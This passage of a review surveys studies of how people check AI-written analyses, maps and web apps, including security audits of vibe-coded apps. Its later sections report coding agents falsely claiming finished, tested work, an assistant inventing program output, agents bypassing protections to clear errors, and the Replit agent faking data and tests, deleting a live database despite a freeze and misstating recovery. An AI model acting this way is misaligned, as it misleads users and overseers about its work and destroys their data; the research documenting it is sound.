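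A second experiment, with 90 new participants, included four false claims. In one, the AI gave the share of visitors aged 45 to 70 who came from email, but it had not selected that age group and had counted everyone. False claims received an average rating of 1.6 on their own, 0.0 with code and −2.2 with readable steps. Participants who saw the readable steps were largely reading a correct verdict, because the tool had already marked the false claims in red and highlighted the discrepancy. Law and colleagues did not test whether people would have spotted the missing selection without the red, and marketing professionals tended to miss omissions of this kind.

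### Checking the data as well as the method

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 professionals at a large software company as they checked answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs code to analyse data. All were experienced in data analysis, but thirteen described themselves as no more than somewhat comfortable with programming, and one had never coded. They had much more than a description to work with. Besides the AI's explanation and code, they could open, sort and filter the original data, the final result, and tables showing the data after each main step.

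In 41 of 52 reviews, the analysts began by checking the AI's method. Once they suspected a problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the numbers made sense. One participant noticed that a list of the top Nivea products left out "Nivea Men", which was a separate brand in the data, and filtered the original table to investigate. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain only Bollywood films. The participant who had never coded found a problem with a hotel ranking while working mainly from the tables.

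The explanation still misled some of them. One task asked how many different products bought in November had been returned, but the AI counted every returned unit. An analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the result when it matched. This check could not expose the mistake because the analyst's expectation came from the same faulty method. Explanations helped more when they stated the AI's assumptions. In the hotel task, the AI said it was "assuming" a column labelled 2021 contained that year's rankings, which gave analysts a specific claim to check against the data.

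Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check, not how well they do it, so their study has no detection rate to compare with the marketing professionals'. The two groups differed in experience as well as access to data. Experienced analysts know to check whether percentages add up to 100 or whether a filter has removed too many rows, but someone without that experience might not know what to look for in the same tables.

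Scientists analysing their own data also want to see more than an explanation. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI agent for scientific analysis, on images of tissue. All ten said that a full explanation and the code would not be enough to trust a result they could not see. Four opened their images in a separate viewer to check. But the biologists also said that plain-language explanations increased their trust, rating the effect 3.9 out of 5 on average. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the analyses were correct, so they could not tell if looking at the images exposed mistakes that the explanations had hidden.

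## Judging by the result on screen: data journalists making maps

The most common check is to run the program and look at the result. This works well for maps because nearly everything the program does appears on the map, whereas a web app can look normal even when it has lost data or has security flaws. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people make interactive maps with and without AI and studied how they decided that a map was right.

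Nine of the 18 participants were experts, all of them professional data journalists. They had used JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, for at least three years and had made maps with it for at least two. The other nine were near-novices, of whom three were professional data journalists and six were students and researchers in fields such as geography. Most had used JavaScript for two years or less, and all had made maps with it for less than a year. Many were skilled cartographers, so they could judge a map far better than its code. The near-novices were not true non-programmers, since some may have known other languages and one was studying computer science. Because all the experts but only a third of the near-novices were data journalists, any difference between the groups may reflect occupation as well as skill.

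### Three ways to make a map

Each participant used three tools. The first was GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that ran GPT-5 and wrote code from typed requests. Participants then ran the code in an online editor. The second was cartokit, a tool in which menus, sliders and buttons change a map and its code at the same time. Researchers call this direct manipulation. The third was cartokit with an added box for typed requests, which also went to GPT-5.

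The sessions began in August 2025. Participants had 30 minutes with each tool to reproduce a different map from *The Washington Post*, given a picture of the map, the article and the data. They then had ten minutes to make any map they liked from other data. The researchers varied the order of the tools. The table gives the results for the *Post* maps.

| | Copilot chat | Controls only | Controls and chat |
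|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the map | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Median time | Over 30 min | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s |
| Average workload reported (0 to 20) | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Five experts and four near-novices finished with Copilot, so knowing JavaScript made little visible difference. When participants had both controls and chat, they made only 6% of their edits by typing requests, mostly for tedious jobs such as copying one layer's styling to another.

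The completion rates don't measure how well people judged their maps. Participants had a picture of the correct map, which few people have when they ask for something new. If they said a map was finished when it lacked a required feature, a researcher told them what to add. The comparison also favored cartokit, which its designers built for maps of this kind. All 18 participants had used mapping or graphics software with controls like cartokit's, while only 11 had programmed with an AI. Ziegler and colleagues found no link between experience with AI and finishing the Copilot task, but with only 18 participants they could easily have missed one.

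### Faults people saw and one they missed

With all three tools, participants judged correctness mainly by looking at the map. This worked when a fault changed something they were watching. One expert asked Copilot to colour the symbols on a map of power plants by category. Copilot added the colours but stopped sizing the symbols by capacity, and the expert noticed at once. Another expert asked the AI in cartokit to make one election layer match another, and saw that the two still differed. The AI had missed three settings, including the opacity and the direction of the colour scale, and the expert corrected them with the controls.

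A map can also look wrong when the program is working as designed. One near-novice mapped broadband access in US counties and expected the symbols to vary in size, but they all looked the same. The participant read the short program beside the map and found that symbol size increased evenly from the lowest value to the highest. Most counties probably had values near the middle, which would explain the similar symbols. Someone unable to read any code would have had less evidence for deciding whether to reject the map.

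The most serious miss came from an expert with 15 years of JavaScript experience, who asked the AI in cartokit to colour an election layer by *pct_dem_lead*, the column for the Democratic lead. GPT-5 instead used *votes_total*, the number of votes cast, and the expert did not notice because the map looked plausible. A map of total votes shows where many people voted rather than whom they voted for, but it still has the lighter and darker areas expected of an election map. Skill with code did not prevent this silent failure because nothing prompted the expert to look at the code.

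The expert could have found the mistake without reading the code, because the menu for the colour column was on screen and would have shown the wrong name. Comparing the colours of a few areas with their known results might also have exposed it. This is a single incident, and the researchers did not plant faults in the maps, so the study does not provide a detection rate. But it does show that an experienced person can miss a serious error even when the evidence is visible on screen.

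People with less practice in reading graphics may do worse. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied newcomers to data visualization who made charts with ChatGPT. Of 60 sessions, 26 produced at least one chart that was unusable or hard to use, or a written conclusion that was factually wrong. Participants drew ten of the wrong conclusions themselves from poorly designed or cluttered charts, rather than copying them from ChatGPT. A bad chart can therefore mislead its reader even without a false statement from the AI.

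### When nothing appeared

More than half of the map-makers at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing. Common causes were a wrong call to the mapping library, a column name that did not exist in the data, and a faulty conversion of the map's shapes. Everyone could tell that the program was wrong, but with a blank screen they had no specific fault to describe. Near-novices typically told Copilot that they saw no map and then repeated the request in slightly different words, or asked it to find its own mistake. These follow-ups usually failed. Copilot sometimes summarized its changes and gave instructions for finding the fault, but participants largely ignored them.

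The amount of code made checking harder. One near-novice received 403 lines and said, "I'm scared." Some participants copied over only the parts they thought they needed, which let them check a little at a time, but two of them introduced new errors that way. Experts could also edit the code themselves, and four of them gave up on Copilot at some point and did so.

A programmer facing a blank screen also knows where to look for the cause. In another work, *Vibe Coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software with AI while thinking aloud. When one programmer got a blank screen, they immediately opened the browser's console, which lists errors, and found the message. The same person often pasted error messages into the AI's chat and asked for a fix. A non-programmer could learn to paste messages too, since it requires no understanding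 of the code, but it does not always fix the problem.

### Describing a fault in something one cannot read

In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined what people do after an AI gets something wrong. The study covers 18 published first-person accounts, 13 of them about making software. Five of the 13 software makers said they had little or no coding ability when they began. One of them, a graphic designer, kept pasting error messages into the tool without success and could not use its explanations of its fixes.

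Sato argues that a request for repair works better when it states a condition that the user can check the next version against. "It's still broken" states no such condition. The founder of a design software company sent six written requests for a page layout without getting what he wanted. He then attached a sketch showing where the columns and menus should go, and had a satisfactory result within two attempts. The condition can also be a test. Another person with very little development skill had repeatedly failed to get a fault fixed, but succeeded after asking the AI for both the repair and a test to confirm it.

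Experienced people can also repeat uninformative complaints. A development manager who published a complete log of prompts sent nine messages about one fault, a selection that disappeared when the user clicked on a neighbouring panel. Seven briefly reported that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the failure occurred, and the last confirmed that the fault was gone. The detailed message came three turns before the repair, so Sato does not credit it with fixing the fault.

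In these accounts, noticing a fault was also different from understanding it. One person who understood very little of the code saw fractions in amounts of money and could tell that the program had stopped storing them as whole numbers. Another, who had started with no programming experience, asked for an email service, and the tool also installed a second login system that conflicted with the first. She could not see the addition in the code and eventually rebuilt the project, the first of three rebuilds. Advice from other people could also be hard to use. The graphic designer passed on a developer friend's suggestion to use "descriptive class names", and the AI carried it out, but she could not act on the friend's comment that the styling was "inlined" because she did not know where the problem was or what to ask for.

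This evidence is only suggestive. People wrote the accounts afterwards, those who can reconstruct what happened are more likely to publish, and Sato chose the cases and did most of the analysis alone. Whoever judged whether a request was checkable could also see whether it had worked. Some of the problems may also have become rarer. In July 2026 Sato told Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 to store money as whole numbers, then asked them to make an unrelated change or reorganize the code. The models kept to the rule in all 23 trials that could be judged, although each trial involved only one short file and a brief conversation.

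### Controls that show what the AI changed

The version of cartokit with both controls and chat gave people a way to see the AI's changes without reading code. Each use of a control makes one edit of a fixed kind, such as setting the column that determines a layer's colours. The finished program is the starting program with all these edits applied in order:

**program = editₙ(… edit₂(edit₁(starting program)) …)**

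When someone types a request, GPT-5 has to answer with a list of the same kinds of edit rather than free-form code, and cartokit rules out any edit that refers to a layer or column that does not exist. The tool then updates the code, the map and the controls together.

After an AI edit, the controls show each of the program's current settings separately, in terms that cartographers already know. One near-novice asked the AI to group election results "by increments of 0.25" and saw the map change. The participant then looked at the controls, saw that the AI had switched the grouping method to "Equal Interval", and guessed that the word "increment" had caused this. The map alone would have been harder to interpret because it combines the effects of every setting. Participants who relied on the map often could not tell how much the AI had changed.

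The controls in cartokit show the settings in use, whereas an explanation written by the AI may not match the code. If a similar panel beside the repair shop's monthly report showed that the report counts "all bookings", the owner would know that it should count "paid bookings".

Restricting the AI to valid edits removed one kind of worry. Participants using either version of cartokit never faced a blank map or said they were concerned that the code might be faulty. But an edit was valid as long as the program ran and drew a map. Choosing the column *votes_total* was valid because the column existed. Five participants worried that the AI had done less or more than they asked. Nobody had this concern when using the controls alone, because they made every change themselves.

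Ziegler and colleagues suggest that cartokit's controls also taught people how to word their requests to Copilot. Participants who had used cartokit first often wrote those requests in its terms, naming the map type, data column and colour scheme. Three of the four near-novices who succeeded with Copilot had used cartokit beforehand. However, the order of the tools meant that two thirds of all participants had done so, so three out of four is close to what chance would produce.

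A tool with these benefits can make only a narrower range of programs. Some participants asked the AI in cartokit for complex analyses that the tool had no controls for, such as combining data from several layers. Ziegler and colleagues note that their findings may hold only in fields with well-established visual tools, such as image editing and 3D modelling. Before someone could make a booking page this way, a designer would have to work out which settings matter and build controls for them. If the AI could also rewrite the code freely, the controls might no longer match the program.

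### A rerun with a coding agent

By 2026 the Copilot setup was out of date, because coding agents can run a program and look at the result themselves. In July the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, their three map tasks, along with the full instructions and pictures of the target maps. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed two of the maps alone. The tasks took about 7 to 21 minutes each.

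The agent also judged its maps by how they looked, using screenshots from its browser. On the third map, the browser could not draw the data well enough for the screenshots to be useful, and the agent styled one layer wrongly and applied the wrong geographic calculation to another. A researcher who knew the data and the task spotted both problems and guided the agent to a solution in two further prompts.

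Ziegler and colleagues expect that agents would make blank screens less common and bring completion rates in the chat condition close to those with cartokit. The 50% completion rate is therefore a poor guide to what people can make with current tools. The finding about the wrong column is less likely to go out of date, because the user still has to work out what the agent changed and whether it was what they wanted. The rerun did not test this, because an expert in the task checked the agent's work.

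### Programmers who look at the app instead of the code

Programmers also seem to check code more like non-programmers when they use agents. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) observed 11 students with programming experience in two 20-minute sessions each. In one session the students used Copilot Chat, which mostly proposed changes for them to apply. In the other they used the agent in the code editor Cursor, which edited the files directly and used Claude Opus 4.6 by default. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar program in the other. The table shows how often they looked at the app or the code between prompts.

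| What they looked at | With chat | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The running app | 47% | 83% |
| The code, in their own project | 73% | 29% |
| The code, in the unfamiliar program | 62% | 34% |

With the agent, students most often went straight from the prompt to the app, skipping both the AI's reply and the code. The fall in code reading was statistically significant, but the researchers report no such result for the rise in app viewing. In the unfamiliar program, students used 39% of their prompts to the agent to report that the app was malfunctioning, compared with 9% of their prompts to the chat tool. One such prompt was "the save & exit button is not working", much like what the near-novices told Copilot about their missing maps.

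Schutz and colleagues also recorded students' brain activity with EEG and found signs of greater mental effort with the agent, including while students looked at the app. Judging by the result may therefore take effort too. But the recordings are noisy, and for one combination of tool and project they came from only three people. Students who had used the agent on the unfamiliar program reported more trust in AI than those who had used it on their own project, although their work was not significantly better. With six people in one group and five in the other, the difference in trust could easily be due to who was in each. The study did not measure how many faults the students missed.

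Even when programmers look at the code, they may not read it closely. Sarkar and Drosos describe people in videos skimming for familiar function names and the overall shape of a change. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. These people were performing for an audience, however, and one skipped a test to keep the video moving. A scientist interviewed for O'Brien's *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) also looked for loops and function calls that seemed familiar. Skimming like this depends on years of experience, so non-programmers cannot copy it.

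For visual work, one of these programmers relied mainly on the screen too. While making an animated diagram, the programmer found misplaced arrows, overlapping labels and a canvas that was too small, all of which a non-programmer could have spotted. In another video, a person building an exchange-rate app wanted rates for a range of dates but asked only for historical rates. The AI provided a box for picking a single date, and the person accepted it because it looked good enough. When they later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the new code still fetched only one date.

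## Judging by ordinary use: published apps with security flaws

A web app, unlike a map, responds to requests that its owner never sees. Suppose the repair shop's page lets customers log in to look up their bookings, phone numbers and payments. The owner creates a customer account, logs in, finds the one test booking and concludes that the page works.

Two different programs could have produced that screen. In the safe one, the database enforces an access rule:

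**return a booking only if its customer = the person logged in**

The unsafe one lacks the rule. Its page still requests only the logged-in customer's bookings, so every screen looks right. But the database will return any booking to anyone who requests it, and a person with some technical knowledge can request bookings without going through the page.

| What happens | Safe version | Unsafe version |
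|---|---|---|
| The owner logs in with the test account | The test booking | The test booking |
| Another customer logs in | That customer's bookings | That customer's bookings |
| A stranger sends a request straight to the database | Nothing | Everyone's bookings |

The owner sees only the first row. They are equally likely to accept either version, however long they use the app, so the likelihood ratio for this flaw is 1. With the March takings, the owner could see the figure but did not know the right one, whereas here the owner knows that customers must not see each other's records but never sees the program fail. A second test account would help only if the page displayed someone else's booking, for example after the owner changed the booking number in the web address.

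### Missing access rules in apps made with Lovable

Lovable is a service that builds web apps from plain-language requests. Many of these apps keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Lovable-Apps* that such an app contacts the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's source. Only the database's access rules, known as row-level security, limit what a visitor can read.

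Matt Palmer reported in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that apps made with Lovable often lacked secure rules, so outsiders could read users' data and insert false data. Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, dated the discovery to 20 March 2025. According to the news article *Bad Vibes Code*, 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps (10%) had the flaw, which exposed names, email addresses and financial information. In his technical notice, *CVE 2025 48757* (2025), Palmer blamed Lovable for not giving projects secure rules by default.

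Lovable disagreed, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, according to the entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. That leaves the check to customers who may be unable to do it. Lovable later added a security scanner, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether the rule was right, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed.

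None of these accounts records whether the apps' makers could read code. A closer case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), its founder said that AI had written all of the code. The founder may still be able to read code, however. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. With those tokens, an outsider could have posted as any agent on the site.

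The problem persisted into late 2026. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and more than half contained personal data. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, so roughly 5% were open. UpGuard blamed apps made by coding agents, but it had searched for sites that used Supabase, regardless of who built them.

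In November, Cornelißen described another security firm's analysis of 34,545 Lovable projects. The firm, Crissy Field, found that 24,664 of them sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and that 7,403 of those projects included email addresses. Some records are meant to be public, and some of the addresses were contact details or test data, so neither figure measures how many projects leaked private data. But the firm also retrieved more than 200,000 chat messages and over 1,000 records with passport numbers. The sample does not represent all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

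### An audit of 200 live apps

These searches looked for one kind of flaw from outside the apps. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined whole apps, including their code. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for traces left by Lovable and Claude Code, and found 74,800 projects. They removed those that looked trivial or lacked documentation, then kept the 9,041 that an AI had started and in which it had made at least 90% of the recorded changes and written at least 90% of the lines. Of these, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 (11%) of those were live on the internet. The researchers audited a random 200 of the live apps.

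Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited every app and produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tried to confirm each one with harmless probes of the live app and discarded those that clearly could not be exploited. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the remaining 1,287 and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable.

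The researchers confirmed 1,186 security flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the median flawed app had six. They rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high, the top two of four severity levels. Three kinds of flaw made up 60% of the total.

| Kind of flaw | Apps affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64% | The app does not properly check what a visitor may see or change |
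| Injection | 54% | The app treats text from a visitor as a command or as part of the page's code |
| Authentication failure | 52% | The app does not properly check who the visitor is |

The count is fairly reliable, because two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the audit's reports and found nothing the audit had missed. It is less clear how far the 91% applies to other apps. All the apps in the audit had public code, and Deng and colleagues did not record the makers' skills, so some makers may have been professional programmers. A flaw can also be exploitable without anyone having exploited it.

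Deng and colleagues then traced how each flaw arose. In 55% of cases, the AI had broken a security rule that was not in the request, such as the rule that the server must check a visitor's permissions. Breaking such a rule often changes nothing on screen, so the shop owner would have to know that the rule exists before asking about it.

Owners could have found some of the other flaws without reading code, by trying things that ought to fail. In one app, the AI had left a note to add the password check later and never did, so the app logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. An owner would not notice this in normal use, but could find it in seconds by deliberately typing a wrong password.

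Judging code by its visible results can even help create a flaw. In 8% of cases, the AI had fixed a visible error by weakening or bypassing a protection. One agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. An owner who had complained about being unable to log in would try again, succeed and consider the problem solved.

### Confidence in insecure code

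Programmers can have this kind of misplaced confidence too. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* According to Andročec's summary in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. The experiment predates agents that build whole apps, so its findings about the code are now mainly of historical interest.

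Other studies from the same period had more mixed results. According to Andročec's review, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found that an assistant had only a small effect on security in a low-level programming task. Asare and colleagues (2023) found that GitHub Copilot repeated known flaws in about a third of cases, but was not consistently worse than human developers. More recently, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a leading agent 200 tasks from real software projects, and it produced working code for 61% of them but secure code for only 10.5%.

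These three studies examine the code more than what people believe about it. Andročec describes no later experiment on confidence, so it is still unclear whether non-programmers are as overconfident as Perry's developers. Non-programmers have less reason to feel sure of the code, but they also have fewer ways to find out that they are wrong.

### Asking for a secure app

Someone who cannot check for these flaws can still ask the AI to avoid them. In August 2026, Andročec tested how much this helps. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six apps twice each, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. The two requests for each app were identical, except that one ended with a list of security requirements, such as limiting each user's access and keeping secret keys out of the code. Andročec examined the 12 programs with automated scanners and by hand, and confirmed 75 of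 85 suspected flaws.

| | Plain request | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws | 51 | 24 |
| Rated critical or high | 13 | 0 |

The worst flaw was in a task-management program built from the plain request. When a user logs in, the program issues a token, a short piece of data that proves the user's identity, and signs it with a secret key. The AI had written the key into the code, so anyone who learned it could forge a token for any user and take over that account. Only manual testing confirmed the danger. The most severe alert from a scanner was a false alarm, so an owner relying on scanners alone would have worried about the wrong problem.

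The sample is too small to say how much the requirements help. The AI built each version only once, so luck accounts for an unknown part of the difference, and Andročec alone decided which flaws were real and how serious they were. The evidence that the requirements help at all is stronger, because the version with security requirements had fewer flaws in all six pairs. If the requirements made no difference, that would happen about once in 64 tries.

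In a much larger follow-up to the six-app study, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 apps with a paragraph of security requirements and 100 without it, for a total of 400. The paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third with both agents. Serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54, so the follow-up did not reproduce the smaller study's clean record.

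To meet the paragraph's requirements, the agents also used roughly twice as many ready-made software packages. Serious warnings about known flaws in such packages rose from 198 to 344, though the rate per package did not rise. Some of these packages were unnecessary. In 38 pairs of apps whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the apps built with the paragraph included login or session software, compared with 17 of those built without it.

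The 400 apps provide little evidence about the shop owner's missing access rule, because a scanner cannot determine which customers are supposed to see which bookings. Most of the reduction was in findings about standard settings that a scanner can recognize, such as those for cookies. Andročec also did not confirm that any finding was exploitable.

Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested requests against 70 flaws chosen from their audit. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each version of the request three times with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and counted how often the flaw returned.

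| Request or setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request, as a non-expert might write it | 26% |
| The same, asking for code ready for production | 11% |
| The same, asking the AI to review its changes | 24% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 46% |
| Short request, with security guidance built into the agent | 12% |

Asking for production-ready code, which anyone can do, more than halved the rate. Asking the AI to review its work barely changed it. The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgment. Deng and colleagues therefore advise people to leave out technical details they don't fully understand. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than Terra on the short request.

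In 21% of the runs in which a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A non-programmer might act on a warning in the chat but would not see a comment in the code.

Even a good request does not replace the missing check. The rates in the table are for one flaw at a time, and an app has many places where something can go wrong. If an app had ten such places, each with an independent 11% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one would be

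**1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%**

With the plain request's 26%, it would be 95%. Real apps will differ, and Deng and colleagues chose flaws that an AI had already produced once. Even so, the app would be safer on average, but its owner would have no better way to tell whether this particular app was safe.

Some checks for missing access rules do not require reading the code. Supabase's dashboard lists tables that are open to the public, and Cornelißen recommends turning on row-level security for every table and then testing with an account that should have no access. Lovable now scans for missing rules whenever someone publishes an app and offers a deeper scan that users must start themselves, though it does not promise that either will find everything. Checking the tables would not catch a forged login token. Crissy Field recommends reviewing access rights, connections to other systems and the separation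 between accounts before an app receives real customer data.

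## Judging by style and by the tool's own claims: students and first-time builders

When a program's flaws do not show up in use, people can still judge it by how neat the code looks and what the AI says about it. Both signals are always available, and even someone who cannot follow the code can check them with almost no effort.

### Beginners reading AI-written code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 near-novices, university students who had completed an introductory Python course but no later programming courses. In each of five tasks, students read a description of a small program and wrote down what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Meta's Code Llama had written for the same problem and wrote down what that code would actually return. Half of the programs were wrong, and the researchers had warned the students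 that the code might contain bugs.

Students got all three answers right for the description in 59% of tasks, but for the code in only 32.5%. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. They did significantly better when the code was correct, perhaps because they could repeat their answers about the description. Of the 32 students, 29 repeated those answers at least once when the code did something different from the description. Only three said they had assumed the code would work.

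One problem was to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "pan" and "tab", a correct program returns "bat" and "nap". One wrong version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "tab" and "pan". The code was tidy, and its comments (plain-language notes that don't affect how a program runs) accurately described all three steps. To catch the error, a reader had to notice that the last step did not belong.

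Across all the tasks, comments had no detectable effect on success. Simpler code, without loops or similar constructs, was no easier to predict either, though the study was too small to rule out modest effects. Four students complained of too few comments and five of too many.

Some students also suspected code merely because its style was unfamiliar. Eighteen students came across Python features they did not know, and 14 commented on the style. Zi and colleagues found that the code students called unfamiliar was typically concise, standard Python. One student thought a function that called itself, which is a normal technique, was a mistake and predicted an error for every input.

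Code Llama is far weaker than current models, but professional-looking code is probably just as unfamiliar to beginners now. Non-programmers would presumably do worse than students who had spent a term learning the language. The study does not give a likelihood ratio because the students predicted results instead of accepting or rejecting programs.

### Why tidy code is weak evidence

Tidiness is a reasonable clue to the quality of a person's code, since someone who chooses clear names and keeps the layout consistent may also have taken care over the calculations. A language model has learned from vast amounts of existing code what usually comes next, so it produces clear names and a consistent layout whether or not the logic is right. The value of tidiness as a signal depends on

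**P(tidy if correct) / P(tidy if wrong)**

Suppose 60% of the programs from a group of freelancers are correct, and 80% of the correct programs are tidy but only 40% of the wrong ones are. Correct programs are then twice as likely as wrong ones to be tidy, and a tidy program has a 75% chance of being correct. Now suppose an AI also gets 60% right, but 99% of its correct programs and 98% of its wrong ones are tidy. Its correct programs are only about 1.01 times as likely to be tidy, so tidiness barely raises the chance above 60%. A messy program from this AI would still be a warning, but the repair shop's owner would rarely see one. The same reasoning applies to a polished booking page.

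People who can read code also pay attention to style. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject changes to real programs. They cited readability most often as their reason, followed by correctness. Readability matters to a team that has to maintain a program, but it does not tell the shop owner whether the monthly takings are correct.

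### Believing that the AI has run the code

An AI's statement that it has tested a program is better evidence that the program works than tidy code is, if the test took place. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied chats from 2023 and 2024 between anonymous users and a free assistant that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The assistant could only read and write text, so it could not open web pages or run code to test it.

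The researchers used AI models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python and then read 754 of them. In 450, the user asked for something the assistant could not do. The most common such request was to read online material (221 conversations), and 84 conversations included a request to run code. One user wrote, "can you run the above code and test if it works".

The assistant explicitly said it lacked an ability in only 31% of the 450 conversations. In others, it invented a result. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program and presented two sets of numbers as the program's output. Both added up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the list. The user could have caught this by comparing the answer with the list, but not by checking the addition.

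The assistant refused most often when users asked for images or other non-text output (63%), which is hard to fake in text, and much less often when they asked it to read online material (25%). Among internet addresses with a conversation in which the user expected web access, 18% had another such conversation. None of the 62 addresses with image requests had another conversation with the same mistake. People may correct a false belief when they can see the request fail, but those who got no image may instead have stopped using the assistant.

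The 450 conversations can't be used to estimate how common these beliefs are, because the researchers looked only for clear cases and some users may have been testing the assistant's limits. The log also doesn't show how many users were non-programmers.

### When agents do run code

Coding agents now routinely run programs, so users are often right to expect them to. Today, users are more likely to be wrong about which version the agent ran or what a successful run proves.

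*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other AI agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions. Nine reports on building or improving an agent conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Four of them gave assurances about code that had never been run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. Users may therefore have more reason to trust an agent when it reports failure than when it reports success.

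Even an honest report of a successful run may mean only that no error appeared. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent carried out tasks in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. The software returned an error when the agent used a wrong field name, but usually not when it broke company policy. In one case, the agent invented a rule for storing damaged LED boards in a fridge and wrote working code based on it. An agent could likewise run the repair shop's report without an error and call it finished, even though the report counts refunded deposits as income.

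*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that it had checked everything, including by running code, and that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent conceded, after a user challenged its report, that the report was inaccurate or unsupported. In one, the agent had changed the code without fixing the problem, and this was discovered only when the user checked. A non-programmer could have noticed either failure by trying the program, but such collections leave out false reports that nobody challenged.

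### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was new to building software this way. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* calls him a venture capital investor, so it is unclear how well he could read code.

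On the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports about a test. The agent also created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Invented records make the result on screen much weaker evidence that the code is correct, because an app full of plausible names looks as though it works.

The agent then deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the loss was 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The company had not realized that the app's test and live versions shared a database. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion but told him the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded.

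Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The false statement about recovery may therefore have been a guess, although SaaStr describes the agent as trying to conceal what it had done. The agent also generated the explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This is no more reliable than its earlier reports, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without any record of why it acted.

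In this case, SaaStr could have lost its data by believing the agent's bad news, so the pattern in *AgentSWE* is not a safe rule. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known then what he knew now. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, making it easier to restore earlier versions, and giving the agent access to the documents. Separate databases protect live data from mistakes during testing even if the user believes a false report.

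### Confidence as a number

An AI could state how likely its program is to be correct instead of calling it finished. Ideally, these estimates would be well calibrated and higher for correct programs than for wrong ones.

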